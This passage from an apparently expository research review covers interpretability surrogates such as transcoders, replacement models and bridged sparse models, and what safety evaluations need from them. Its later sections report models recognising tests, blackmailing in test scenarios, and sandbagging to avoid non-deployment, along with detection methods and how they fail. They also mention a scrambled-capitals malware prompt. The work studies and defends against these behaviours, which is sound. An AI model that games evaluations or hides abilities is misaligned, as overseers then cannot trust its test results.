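where $h$ is the MLP's input, $\hat y$ is the prediction and $f$ is a non-linear step such as ReLU. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what feature $i$ responds to, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it adds to the output. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on active features, so nearly all of $z$ is zero for any one token. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

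A transcoder approximates an MLP's output from its input, which lets a researcher trace how a feature before the MLP influences features after it. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs an activation from itself, so its features describe what is present at one point in the network.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced replacement models built from cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

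$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

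A cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers at once, which makes the results easier to read. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activate other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in the first layer.

The shorter chain may also misrepresent the target. In the ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder shows none of these steps. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the target works that way too, the cross-layer transcoder has the wrong mechanism. A researcher who wanted to interrupt the process halfway would also have no intermediate features to ablate in the cross-layer transcoder.

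### Building the replacement model

Once the transcoders exist, the replacement model takes little extra work:

1. Run the target on a large body of text and record the residual stream and the MLP output at every layer.
2. Train the transcoders to predict the MLP outputs.
3. Start a new forward pass with the target's own embeddings, attention and normalisation.
4. At each layer, compute the features from the current residual stream and add their predicted output instead of the MLP's.

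In step 4, the residual stream contains errors from earlier layers, so the transcoders soon receive inputs unlike their training data, and the errors can compound. The replacement model for the 18-layer network gave the same most likely token as its target in 50% of test cases. The rate on ordinary text is probably higher, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the target predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Even so, the two models are far from behaving identically.

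### An exact match on one prompt

Researchers get closer by building a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, explain the construction clearly. They apply it to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in four steps, so their version also fixes one of those steps. They run the original network once on the chosen input and then make three substitutions:

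- Each normalisation step keeps dividing by the number it used in that run.
- Each attention module keeps the attention probabilities from that run, so every position goes on drawing on the others in the same proportions.
- A transcoder replaces each MLP, with a saved error term added to its output.

The error term is the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's in the original run. If $m$ is the MLP, $t$ the transcoder and $x_0$ the input in that run, the local replacement model computes

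$$t(x) + \big(m(x_0) - t(x_0)\big)$$

At $x = x_0$ the two transcoder terms cancel, leaving $m(x_0)$. The match is exact for any transcoder, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence that the transcoder resembles the MLP.

When a perturbation changes $x$, the terms no longer cancel. Let the MLP be $m(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the transcoder $t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the original input 3. The MLP gives 4 and the transcoder gives 3, so the error term is 1.

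| Input | MLP | Transcoder plus error term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (original run) | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the input by 2 changes the target's output by 4 but the local replacement model's by only 2. Such a mismatch can occur even when the error term is small. The transcoder $\tfrac{4}{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ gives 4 at an input of 3, as the target does, so it needs no error term there, but at an input of 5 it gives about 6.7 instead of 8. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

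Researchers accept these restrictions because they make the interactions between features linear. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to any feature $t$ is a sum of contributions

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

from earlier features $s$, token embeddings and error terms, plus constants. Here $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The network of these contributions is called an attribution graph, and researchers prune it to the features that matter most for the output.

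Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph contains a direct link from the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. If a perturbation would have made the target attend to a different word, the local replacement model can't reproduce the change.

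### The same perturbation in both models

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the local replacement model's response to a perturbation differs from the target's. They perturbed both models at one token position by adding the direction a feature responds to, adding a random direction, or changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, they compared the resulting change in the two models' activations.

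One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the surrogate and the target had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown, the similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 (angles of 53 to 37 degrees), depending on the layer and the type of perturbation. The researchers had frozen attention in the target as well, so these figures exclude any differences in attention patterns.

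Even 0.8 may overstate how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs. Both models carry the added vector forward in the residual stream, whatever their MLPs or transcoders do. Suppose that vector has length 1, and that the MLP and the transcoder each respond with a vector of length 0.5, at right angles to it and to each other. If the comparison covers the whole residual stream, the cosine similarity is

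$$\frac{1}{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

although the two responses have nothing in common.

Over later layers, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual vector, the target divides by a number twice as large, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs better, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more accurate response to perturbation.

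The graph predicted the order of effects more reliably than their size. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph, this time in the target, and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence estimated from the graph was 0.72. A local replacement model therefore seems more useful for choosing which features to test than for predicting how much the output will change.

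### Matching an MLP and matching the whole model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, separate two measures of a replacement. Reconstruction is how closely the substitute matches the MLP's output, usually reported as the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

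where $\bar y$ is the average MLP output. A value of 0 is perfect, and a value above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions match the target's once the substitutes are in place, which they measure by KL divergence.

A substitute's squared error may not match its effect on the model's output, because later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. Suppose an MLP outputs (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. A substitute that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number those layers use, while one that outputs (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 and changes nothing downstream.

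Shabalin and Piotrowski found such a disagreement in practice. They built a replacement from the target's own neurons by keeping only the strongest activations at each token, around 50 of them, and setting the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone gave an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. They then trained a linear correction for each layer,

$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y_{\text{pruned}} + b$$

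and the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders. The FVU remained much higher. Adding more terms to the correction improved the FVU but not the KL divergence, and the pattern was similar in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

The correction for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights, whereas a transcoder with 262,000 features has about 1.3 billion. But the researchers trained the correction partly to lower KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Transcoders might do better on KL divergence if they were also trained to lower it.

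Pruned neurons have another advantage for perturbation tests, because each one is also a neuron in the target, so the researcher doesn't have to find a match. The correction interferes somewhat. A neuron that adds the vector $u$ to the MLP's output in the target adds $W_{\text{recon}}u$ in the replacement, so ablating it removes a different vector in each.

### How transcoder features respond to small changes

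When an MLP's input changes by a small amount $\delta$, its output changes by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. A transcoder also has a Jacobian, and each active feature contributes one term to it. In the local replacement model example, the MLP's slope at the original input is 2 and the transcoder's is 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B, using cosine similarity over all matrix entries. The similarity was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from "neuron features", whose input and output vectors both closely match a single neuron's. The remaining features together reached about 0.05. In the later layers, pruned neurons with no correction matched or outperformed the transcoder.

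Most features are not neuron features. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were 8.9% of all features, but they fired so often that they made up 63.8% of feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%.

The other features also depend heavily on chance. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that had a close match in the other transcoder. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and nearly half of those were neuron features. A feature that a researcher ablates in one transcoder might therefore not exist in another trained from different starting weights. In one of the two training setups, features that didn't match a neuron had also stayed fairly close to their random starting values.

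Such features may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. This was almost never true of the best neurons. But the researchers are unsure whether the target itself represents everything that transcoders find.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results concern transcoders that each imitate one layer. They used derivatives, which predict the response only to small changes, and didn't test larger interventions this way. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, they found that features that wrote more to later layers resembled single neurons less. They think this may help explain why cross-layer transcoders can be unfaithful, a problem that Lange and colleagues described in February 2026.

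### Perturbing the target with the surrogate's features

An explanation drawn from a substitute describes the substitute and may not hold for the target. Barez and colleagues raise this objection in their 2026 survey when they describe the proxy fidelity problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstractions.

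The usual reply is that researchers can measure the effects in the original. Anyone who has built a replacement model has the target's weights and can run the perturbation on a same-weights copy. To change a feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$, they add

$$(a' - a)\,d$$

to the target's MLP output, where $d$ is the feature's output vector. The replacement model then supplies only the vector, and the response comes from the target's own later layers.

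Hanna and Ameisen used feature interventions to study planning in the Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" over "a" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun that were already active at "is". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, which suggests that the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. The interventions hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models favour "a" by default.

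Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku were more mixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model "36+59=" and reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. When they instead reversed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 = 12.

Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. In the earlier numerical example, the transcoder's feature contributes 3 to an MLP output of 4. Ablating it leaves 1 in both the local replacement model and the target, because the ablation subtracts the same 3 from the same 4. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that with attention frozen, an experiment is almost certain to confirm the direct effect of one feature on another. A more meaningful test is whether the downstream features and the output change as the graph predicts.

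The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the intervention. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so they had to use negative multiples of the features' normal values. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the one feature that promotes A as the second letter of that completion had little effect until they set it to −5 times its original value. They suspect that perturbing the known features captures only part of the mechanism. An effect in the expected direction is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the layer range and strength in advance.

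Mazur and colleagues took more precautions with FLUX.1[schnell]. To test a feature, they replace only the MLP that contains it with a transcoder, and multiply the feature by a chosen number, where zero ablates it. The rest of the network runs as usual, including 41 later blocks that the attribution graphs don't cover, so errors from other transcoders can't accumulate as they would in a full replacement model. The researchers then judge the finished picture.

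In ten experiments, annotators compared a normal picture with an altered one made from the same random noise. They answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention had produced the change. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, who agreed fairly well. One experiment tested interventions on a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. The researchers changed features chosen from the attribution graph, the target feature alone, or features chosen only because they tended to be active alongside the target. Changing the graph's features corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the co-active features.

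Two other image generators gave similar results on the colour prior, though one reproduced only the direction of the effect. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their examples. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, but did so before they knew whether the intervention would work. The comparison supports using the graphs to choose what to perturb, but it doesn't show how accurately the graphs predict the size of an effect.

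### Sparse models joined to the target by bridges

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried replacing the whole network, including the attention modules that transcoders leave in place. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections, which a person can follow. On 20 simple coding tasks, the smallest circuit that could do the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary ("dense") model with the same training loss.

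A sparse model trained alone is just a different network. To connect one to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train it alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention module and each MLP. The encoder $f_i$ of bridge $i$ converts the dense model's activations $h_i^{\text{d}}$ into sparse-model activations, and the decoder $g_i$ converts the sparse model's $h_i^{\text{s}}$ back. Besides the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, training minimises three terms. The first penalises inaccurate translation in either direction:

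$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}),\, h_i^{\text{s}}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}),\, h_i^{\text{d}}\big)$$

NMSE is the normalised mean squared error. The other two terms come from hybrid passes, which start in one model and finish in the other. Let $y^{\text{d}}$ be the dense model's output, and let $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ be the parts of the sparse and dense models from point $i$ onwards. The terms are

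$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\, S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\, D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big)$$

For example, the dense model might process a prompt up to its third layer. A bridge then translates the activations, and the sparse model completes the pass. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that the final output resembles the dense model's. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense parts, but even a four-layer model has eight parts that can each be sparse or dense, which makes 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues therefore switch models only once per pass.

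Hybrid passes address the problem illustrated by networks A and B, whose outputs were equal but whose hidden layers were related by an unknown matrix $Q$. The bridge translates activations between the two models, and the passes train the sparse model's later layers to treat translated activations much as the target's later layers would. But training uses only activations from ordinary text, so it doesn't directly constrain how the two models respond when someone changes a single channel (one number in the residual vector).

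Gao and colleagues tested this in two small experiments, both on the same four-layer dense model. They chose a channel by hand in the sparse model's circuit and mapped a change in it to the dense model:

1. Run the sparse model on the original prompt and on a contrasting prompt, and subtract the channel's activations at each token.
2. Multiply the difference by the row of the bridge that belongs to this channel, adjusted for the two models' different scales.
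3. Multiply the result by a strength between 0 and 1 and add it to the dense model's activations.

In the first experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, so the model should close it with another. One channel in the sparse model recorded the type of quotation mark. When the researchers changed this channel towards its value for a single mark, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

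The second experiment tested whether the model would end a line of code correctly, with a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". The chosen channel was strongly negative throughout lines that should end in a colon, such as those beginning with "if" or "while". For the prompt "return True", the researchers moved this channel towards its value for "while True". This made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the experiment with quotation marks.

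These experiments come closer to testing interventional equivalence between separate networks than most work on trained surrogates, because the researchers change one network and measure the response in the other. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They cover two simple tasks, one tiny target and channels that the researchers chose because they looked important. They also show only that the effects agree in direction, not in size. The method requires the target's activations during training. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole leading model this way. They suggest instead training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of prompts, such as prompts about refusal or deception.

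### Prompts unlike the training data

In the 2023 paper *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified their internal representations by reducing the dimensions or grouping similar values. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on inputs that required generalisation, so a simplified model can seem accurate until the inputs change. In some cases only the original generalised, and in others the simplified version generalised better.

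Transcoders can have similar trouble. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. In the attribution graph, almost everything at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They point out that such a prompt is very unlike the ordinary text on which a transcoder learns to predict the MLPs' outputs. Many attacks on a model's safeguards use unusual prompts because ordinary training data contains few of them, which also makes the model's responses to them hard to explain.

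Studying a simpler model can also help researchers correctly predict how other models behave on unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their sparse models selects one or two brackets to close a list. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. The average should therefore fall as the list gets longer, from 0.2 for two open brackets among 10 tokens to 0.05 for two among 40.

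The researchers predicted that the sparse model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with all its other components in place. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although the researchers had found the mechanism in the sparse model. An evaluator could check this prediction on a closed model through its ordinary interface, because the test only requires giving the model an input and reading its output. The shared failure doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since a different mechanism could cause the same mistake.

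## What safety tests need from a surrogate and how to check its results

To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, evaluators steer it away from that recognition. They add random noise to its weights to find out whether it is hiding an ability. Both tests depend on details of the target's internals that a surrogate can easily lack.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

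A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that a prompt is a test. The awareness is verbalised if the model mentions it in its written reasoning. If the model behaves better because it recognises the test, its test results will look better than its behaviour with real users.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to try to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this awareness had increased during the model's later training, and internal features related to evaluation had become more active. Researchers steered along those features and along vectors computed from contrasting texts, such as ones that present a scenario as fictional or real. The model then mentioned testing less often.

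A later system card, apparently for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a similar experiment. According to extracts in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic also used a test in which a model can blackmail someone. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, indicated that the unsteered model very often recognised this as a test without saying so. Steering substantially reduced this unspoken awareness.

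It is hard to tell whether a steered model behaves as it would in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* addresses this by training a model to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. The researchers therefore knew how the model would behave in deployment, and steering produced that behaviour.

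Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude, so in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, which Bloom runs, repeated the method on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download GLM-5's weights. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, it is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. The team used the blackmail test and, like Anthropic, steered at every layer at once. They also checked that the steered model could still solve mathematics problems and call software tools.

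The control vectors, which the team had computed from sentences unrelated to evaluation, had surprising effects. One pair of sentences differed only in whether a woman put a book on the bottom shelf or the top shelf. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, says this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment, but gives no percentages. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but never did when steered towards the top shelf, where it often remarked on being in a test. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect. The team still thought that Anthropic had probably found models gaming evaluations, but wanted more evidence.

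The random controls in Anthropic's experiment may have had smaller effects because they were a different kind of vector. If they were random directions in a residual stream of 5,000 dimensions, each would typically have a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.014$ with any particular direction the model uses. But the difference between the model's activations on two real sentences lies along directions it uses.

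An evaluator can allow for this by comparing the evaluation vector with many unrelated sentence contrasts of the same length. Suppose there are $k$ such controls, and $j$ of them change the blackmail rate at least as much as the evaluation vector does. If the evaluation vector were nothing special, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $k+1$ vectors, so the p-value is

$$p = \frac{j+1}{k+1}$$

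With 19 controls and none as strong as the evaluation vector, $p$ is 0.05. One bookshelf vector that matches it raises $p$ to 0.10.

### What a result on GLM-5 says about a closed model

The GLM-5 result alone is enough to show that unrelated steering vectors aren't always harmless controls. Anthropic can run the same controls on its own weights to see whether Claude has the problem too. But the GLM-5 result can't be used to estimate how often a steered Claude would resort to blackmail, or how strongly a bookshelf vector would affect Claude.

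There are good reasons not to apply the surrogate's numbers to the deployed model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that changing test awareness affected how readily open models complied with harmful requests, and that the effect differed between models. GLM-5 may also be unusual, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no verbalised awareness in most of the open models it tested on similar scenarios. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated it even in capable models, so a difference in prompts could look like a difference between models.

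Steering strengths may not carry over either. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes attempts to steer models into answering a factual question incorrectly. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write simple code, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. A strength chosen on a small open model might therefore have no effect on a larger closed model, and a higher strength might make it incoherent.

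A surrogate trained on the closed model's answers wouldn't solve these problems. Suppose the closed model never blackmails anyone in test-like scenarios because it recognises them as tests. Its answers show only that it refrains from blackmail, so the surrogate can learn to refrain in every such scenario without representing tests. Steering the surrogate away from test awareness would then leave its behaviour unchanged, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the closed model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising the test.

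An evaluator can at least use features from a replacement model for steering, provided they apply the steering to the target's own weights. Measuring how much awareness affects the deployed model's behaviour therefore requires a copy with the same weights, which should also have the deployed system prompt.

### Adding noise to reveal a hidden ability

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. A developer might arrange it, or a model might do it because it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test based on the idea that noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability:

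1. Measure the model's accuracy $b$ with its weights unaltered.
2. Add an independent random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and measure the accuracy again.
3. Repeat this for 100 values of $\sigma$ up to 0.01, with five random seeds.
4. Divide the best accuracy $m$ by $b$ to get the improvement ratio $\phi = m/b$.

For an honest model, $\phi$ should stay close to 1. Tice and colleagues tested models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt, their training, or an incentive. The trained models were "password-locked", meaning they performed well only when the prompt contained a certain phrase.

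| Model and task | Cause of underperformance | $\phi$, honest | $\phi$, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MMLU exam questions | Instruction | 1.055 | 1.521 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K mathematics | Instruction | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K mathematics | Password | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K mathematics | Incentive | 1.075 | 1.515 |

The Mistral Large case is the most realistic. Nobody told the model to underperform, but it came across a developer's note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6%, while two of the noised versions scored 100%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. A simple classifier that used only $\phi$ identified sandbagging with 96.2% average accuracy on models left out of its training.

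Some of the multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. The researchers had instructed models to get most answers wrong, so a model might score 10% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Noise that made this model guess would give $\phi = 2.5$ without revealing any knowledge. This doesn't explain the results on GSM8K, where a model is unlikely to guess the right answer.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capability*, a small replication with another model and dataset, found that the method worked for some seeds. The sandbagging model had often skipped its reasoning and guessed.

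The method did much worse against models that experts had trained to escape detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team fine-tuned five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two were, named Cedar and Oak. Cedar had learned to imitate the probabilities of a weaker model unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on a series of computer-security puzzles. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two when it could train them.

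After the contest, the researchers tried noise injection on Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlap heavily. If the spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have the higher ratio only about 66% of the time. In models that Taylor and colleagues had only prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically around 2. They call the method unreliable and note that it requires many runs, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

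Training on one correct worked example of a task restored both Cedar and Oak to full performance on that task. But it also raised one honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. This test also changes the weights, so it requires either a copy with the same weights or a company that will do the training.

If noise or steering changes a sandbagging model's score, the evaluator still has to find out why. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* combined noise and steering on Llama-3.1 8B. Its evaluation-awareness direction distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of about 0.81, but, as the title indicates, this was not the same as detecting deliberate underperformance.

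### Why noise injection needs the target's own weights

Networks A and C gave the same outputs but had very different sensitivities to noise in their hidden units. Noise in the weights can be equally misleading.

Suppose a model answers correctly when $4 - g$ is positive, where 4 is the contribution of its ability and $g$ is the strength of whatever suppresses that ability. Let $g$ be the product of two weights and equal 5, so the model answers wrongly. In network D both weights are $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and in network E they are 0.05 and 100. The evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to both weights. In D, $g$ then varies by about 0.06, so it practically never falls below 4. In E it varies by about 2 and falls below 4 in 31% of runs. The evaluator would therefore catch E sandbagging within a few runs but would not catch D, although the two networks behave identically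 without noise.

For the same reason, the evaluator should use the raw weights, since folding rescales some of them. A replacement model is unsuitable because noise in a transcoder's weights does not correspond to any noise in the MLP's weights.

A trained surrogate can miss a target's hidden ability or falsely suggest one. A student that starts from random weights learns the target's poor answers and has no hidden ability for noise to reveal. If the student starts from a capable open model, training on poor answers may suppress that model's ability without removing it. The red team made Cedar in roughly this way from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An evaluator who distilled a truly weak target into the same Llama model might build something very like Cedar. If noise or a worked example then restored the Llama model's ability, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the target was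 hiding an ability.

Tice and colleagues call their method "grey-box" because the tester must be allowed to change the weights but needn't see them. (Casper and colleagues use the term differently.) A company could therefore run the test for an outsider who supplies only the noise levels, seeds and questions.

### Checking a surrogate against the target

An evaluator who has built a surrogate can measure how well it predicts the target's responses if the company will run a limited number of perturbations on an offline copy of the target, which serves no users:

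1. The evaluator defines a population of perturbations, including the layers, types, strengths and prompts, and draws 2,000 at random. They also fix the rule that matches each one to a perturbation of the target.
2. They run all 2,000 on the surrogate, record the change in a chosen number, such as the log-odds of refusing, and deposit these predictions with a third party.
3. The third party draws 200 of the 2,000 at random, and the company runs the matching perturbations on the offline copy.
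4. The evaluator compares the two sets of results by sign, size and worst case.
5. They repeat the procedure with prompts unlike those used to build the surrogate.

For steering, the matching rule can be a recipe, such as "compute the vector from these text pairs, two thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to a tenth of the average activation's length". Fixing the rule in advance prevents the evaluator from adjusting it until the models agree. Drawing the perturbations at random prevents either side from choosing ones on which it expects the models to agree.

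Suppose 190 of the 200 signs agree, meaning that both models became more likely to refuse or both became less likely. The rate of agreement is $\hat p = 0.95$. A 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method with $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.942 \pm 0.031$$

or about 91% to 97%. This interval is valid only for perturbations drawn in the same way. If the evaluator drew steering vectors with strengths up to 1, it doesn't cover ablation or a strength of 3, and it doesn't cover perturbations that someone chose because they looked dangerous. Twenty strengths of each of ten vectors would also provide much less information than 200 separate vectors.

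Agreement on 95% of signs may be weaker evidence than it seems, because some agreement occurs by chance. If 90% of the perturbations reduce refusal in each of two unrelated models, the models will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of signs by chance. The evaluator should report this baseline alongside the measured agreement. Effects below the rounding floor have no meaningful sign, so the evaluator should count them separately.

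A surrogate's effects can have the same signs as the target's but different sizes. If three perturbations change the surrogate's log-odds by 2, 4 and 6 and the target's by 1, 2 and 3, the signs all agree and the correlation is perfect, but the surrogate overstates each effect by a factor of two. Evaluators can correct a consistent factor, but not errors that vary between perturbations, so they should report both the slope of the target's effects against the surrogate's and the typical error that remains after correcting for it.

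By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most $3/200 = 1.5\%$ of perturbations drawn in the same way would give an error larger than the largest in the sample, but those errors could be any size.

The ten disagreements may also be concentrated in one group of perturbations. If 25 of the 200 perturbations concerned refusals of weapons requests and all ten disagreements were among them, agreement for that group would be only 60%, with an interval of about 41% to 77%. The evaluator should choose such groups beforehand, because anyone who searches through enough of them will find one with poor agreement by chance.

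Results on unfamiliar prompts should be reported separately. If 150 of 200 signs agree in a second sample of prompts in rare languages and known attacks, the agreement rate for that sample is 75%, and the combined rate of 85% describes neither sample. A claim about how attackers could manipulate the model should be based on the 75% rate.

### Whether access makes the surrogate unnecessary

This check requires running the target, and an evaluator with unrestricted use of an offline copy could run the safety test on it directly, without a surrogate. A surrogate is still useful if the evaluator's access is limited, since a company might agree to 200 runs but not to 20,000, or if the evaluator wants to explore without showing the company what they are looking for.

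Suppose an evaluator wants to find perturbations that make a model explain how to build a weapon. They try 20,000 on the surrogate, and 200 of these would work on the target. Suppose also that the surrogate gives the right verdict 95% of the time, both for perturbations that work and for those that don't:

| | Would work on the target | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts success | 190 | 990 |
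| Surrogate predicts failure | 10 | 18,810 |

Only 190 of the 1,180 predicted successes (16%) are real. An evaluator who reported a success on the surrogate without checking it on the target would usually be wrong, despite the surrogate's 95% accuracy. But running those 1,180 on the target would find 95% of the real successes with about 6% of the runs needed to test everything. So the surrogate is useful for deciding what to test on the target, even when its individual results aren't reliable enough to report.

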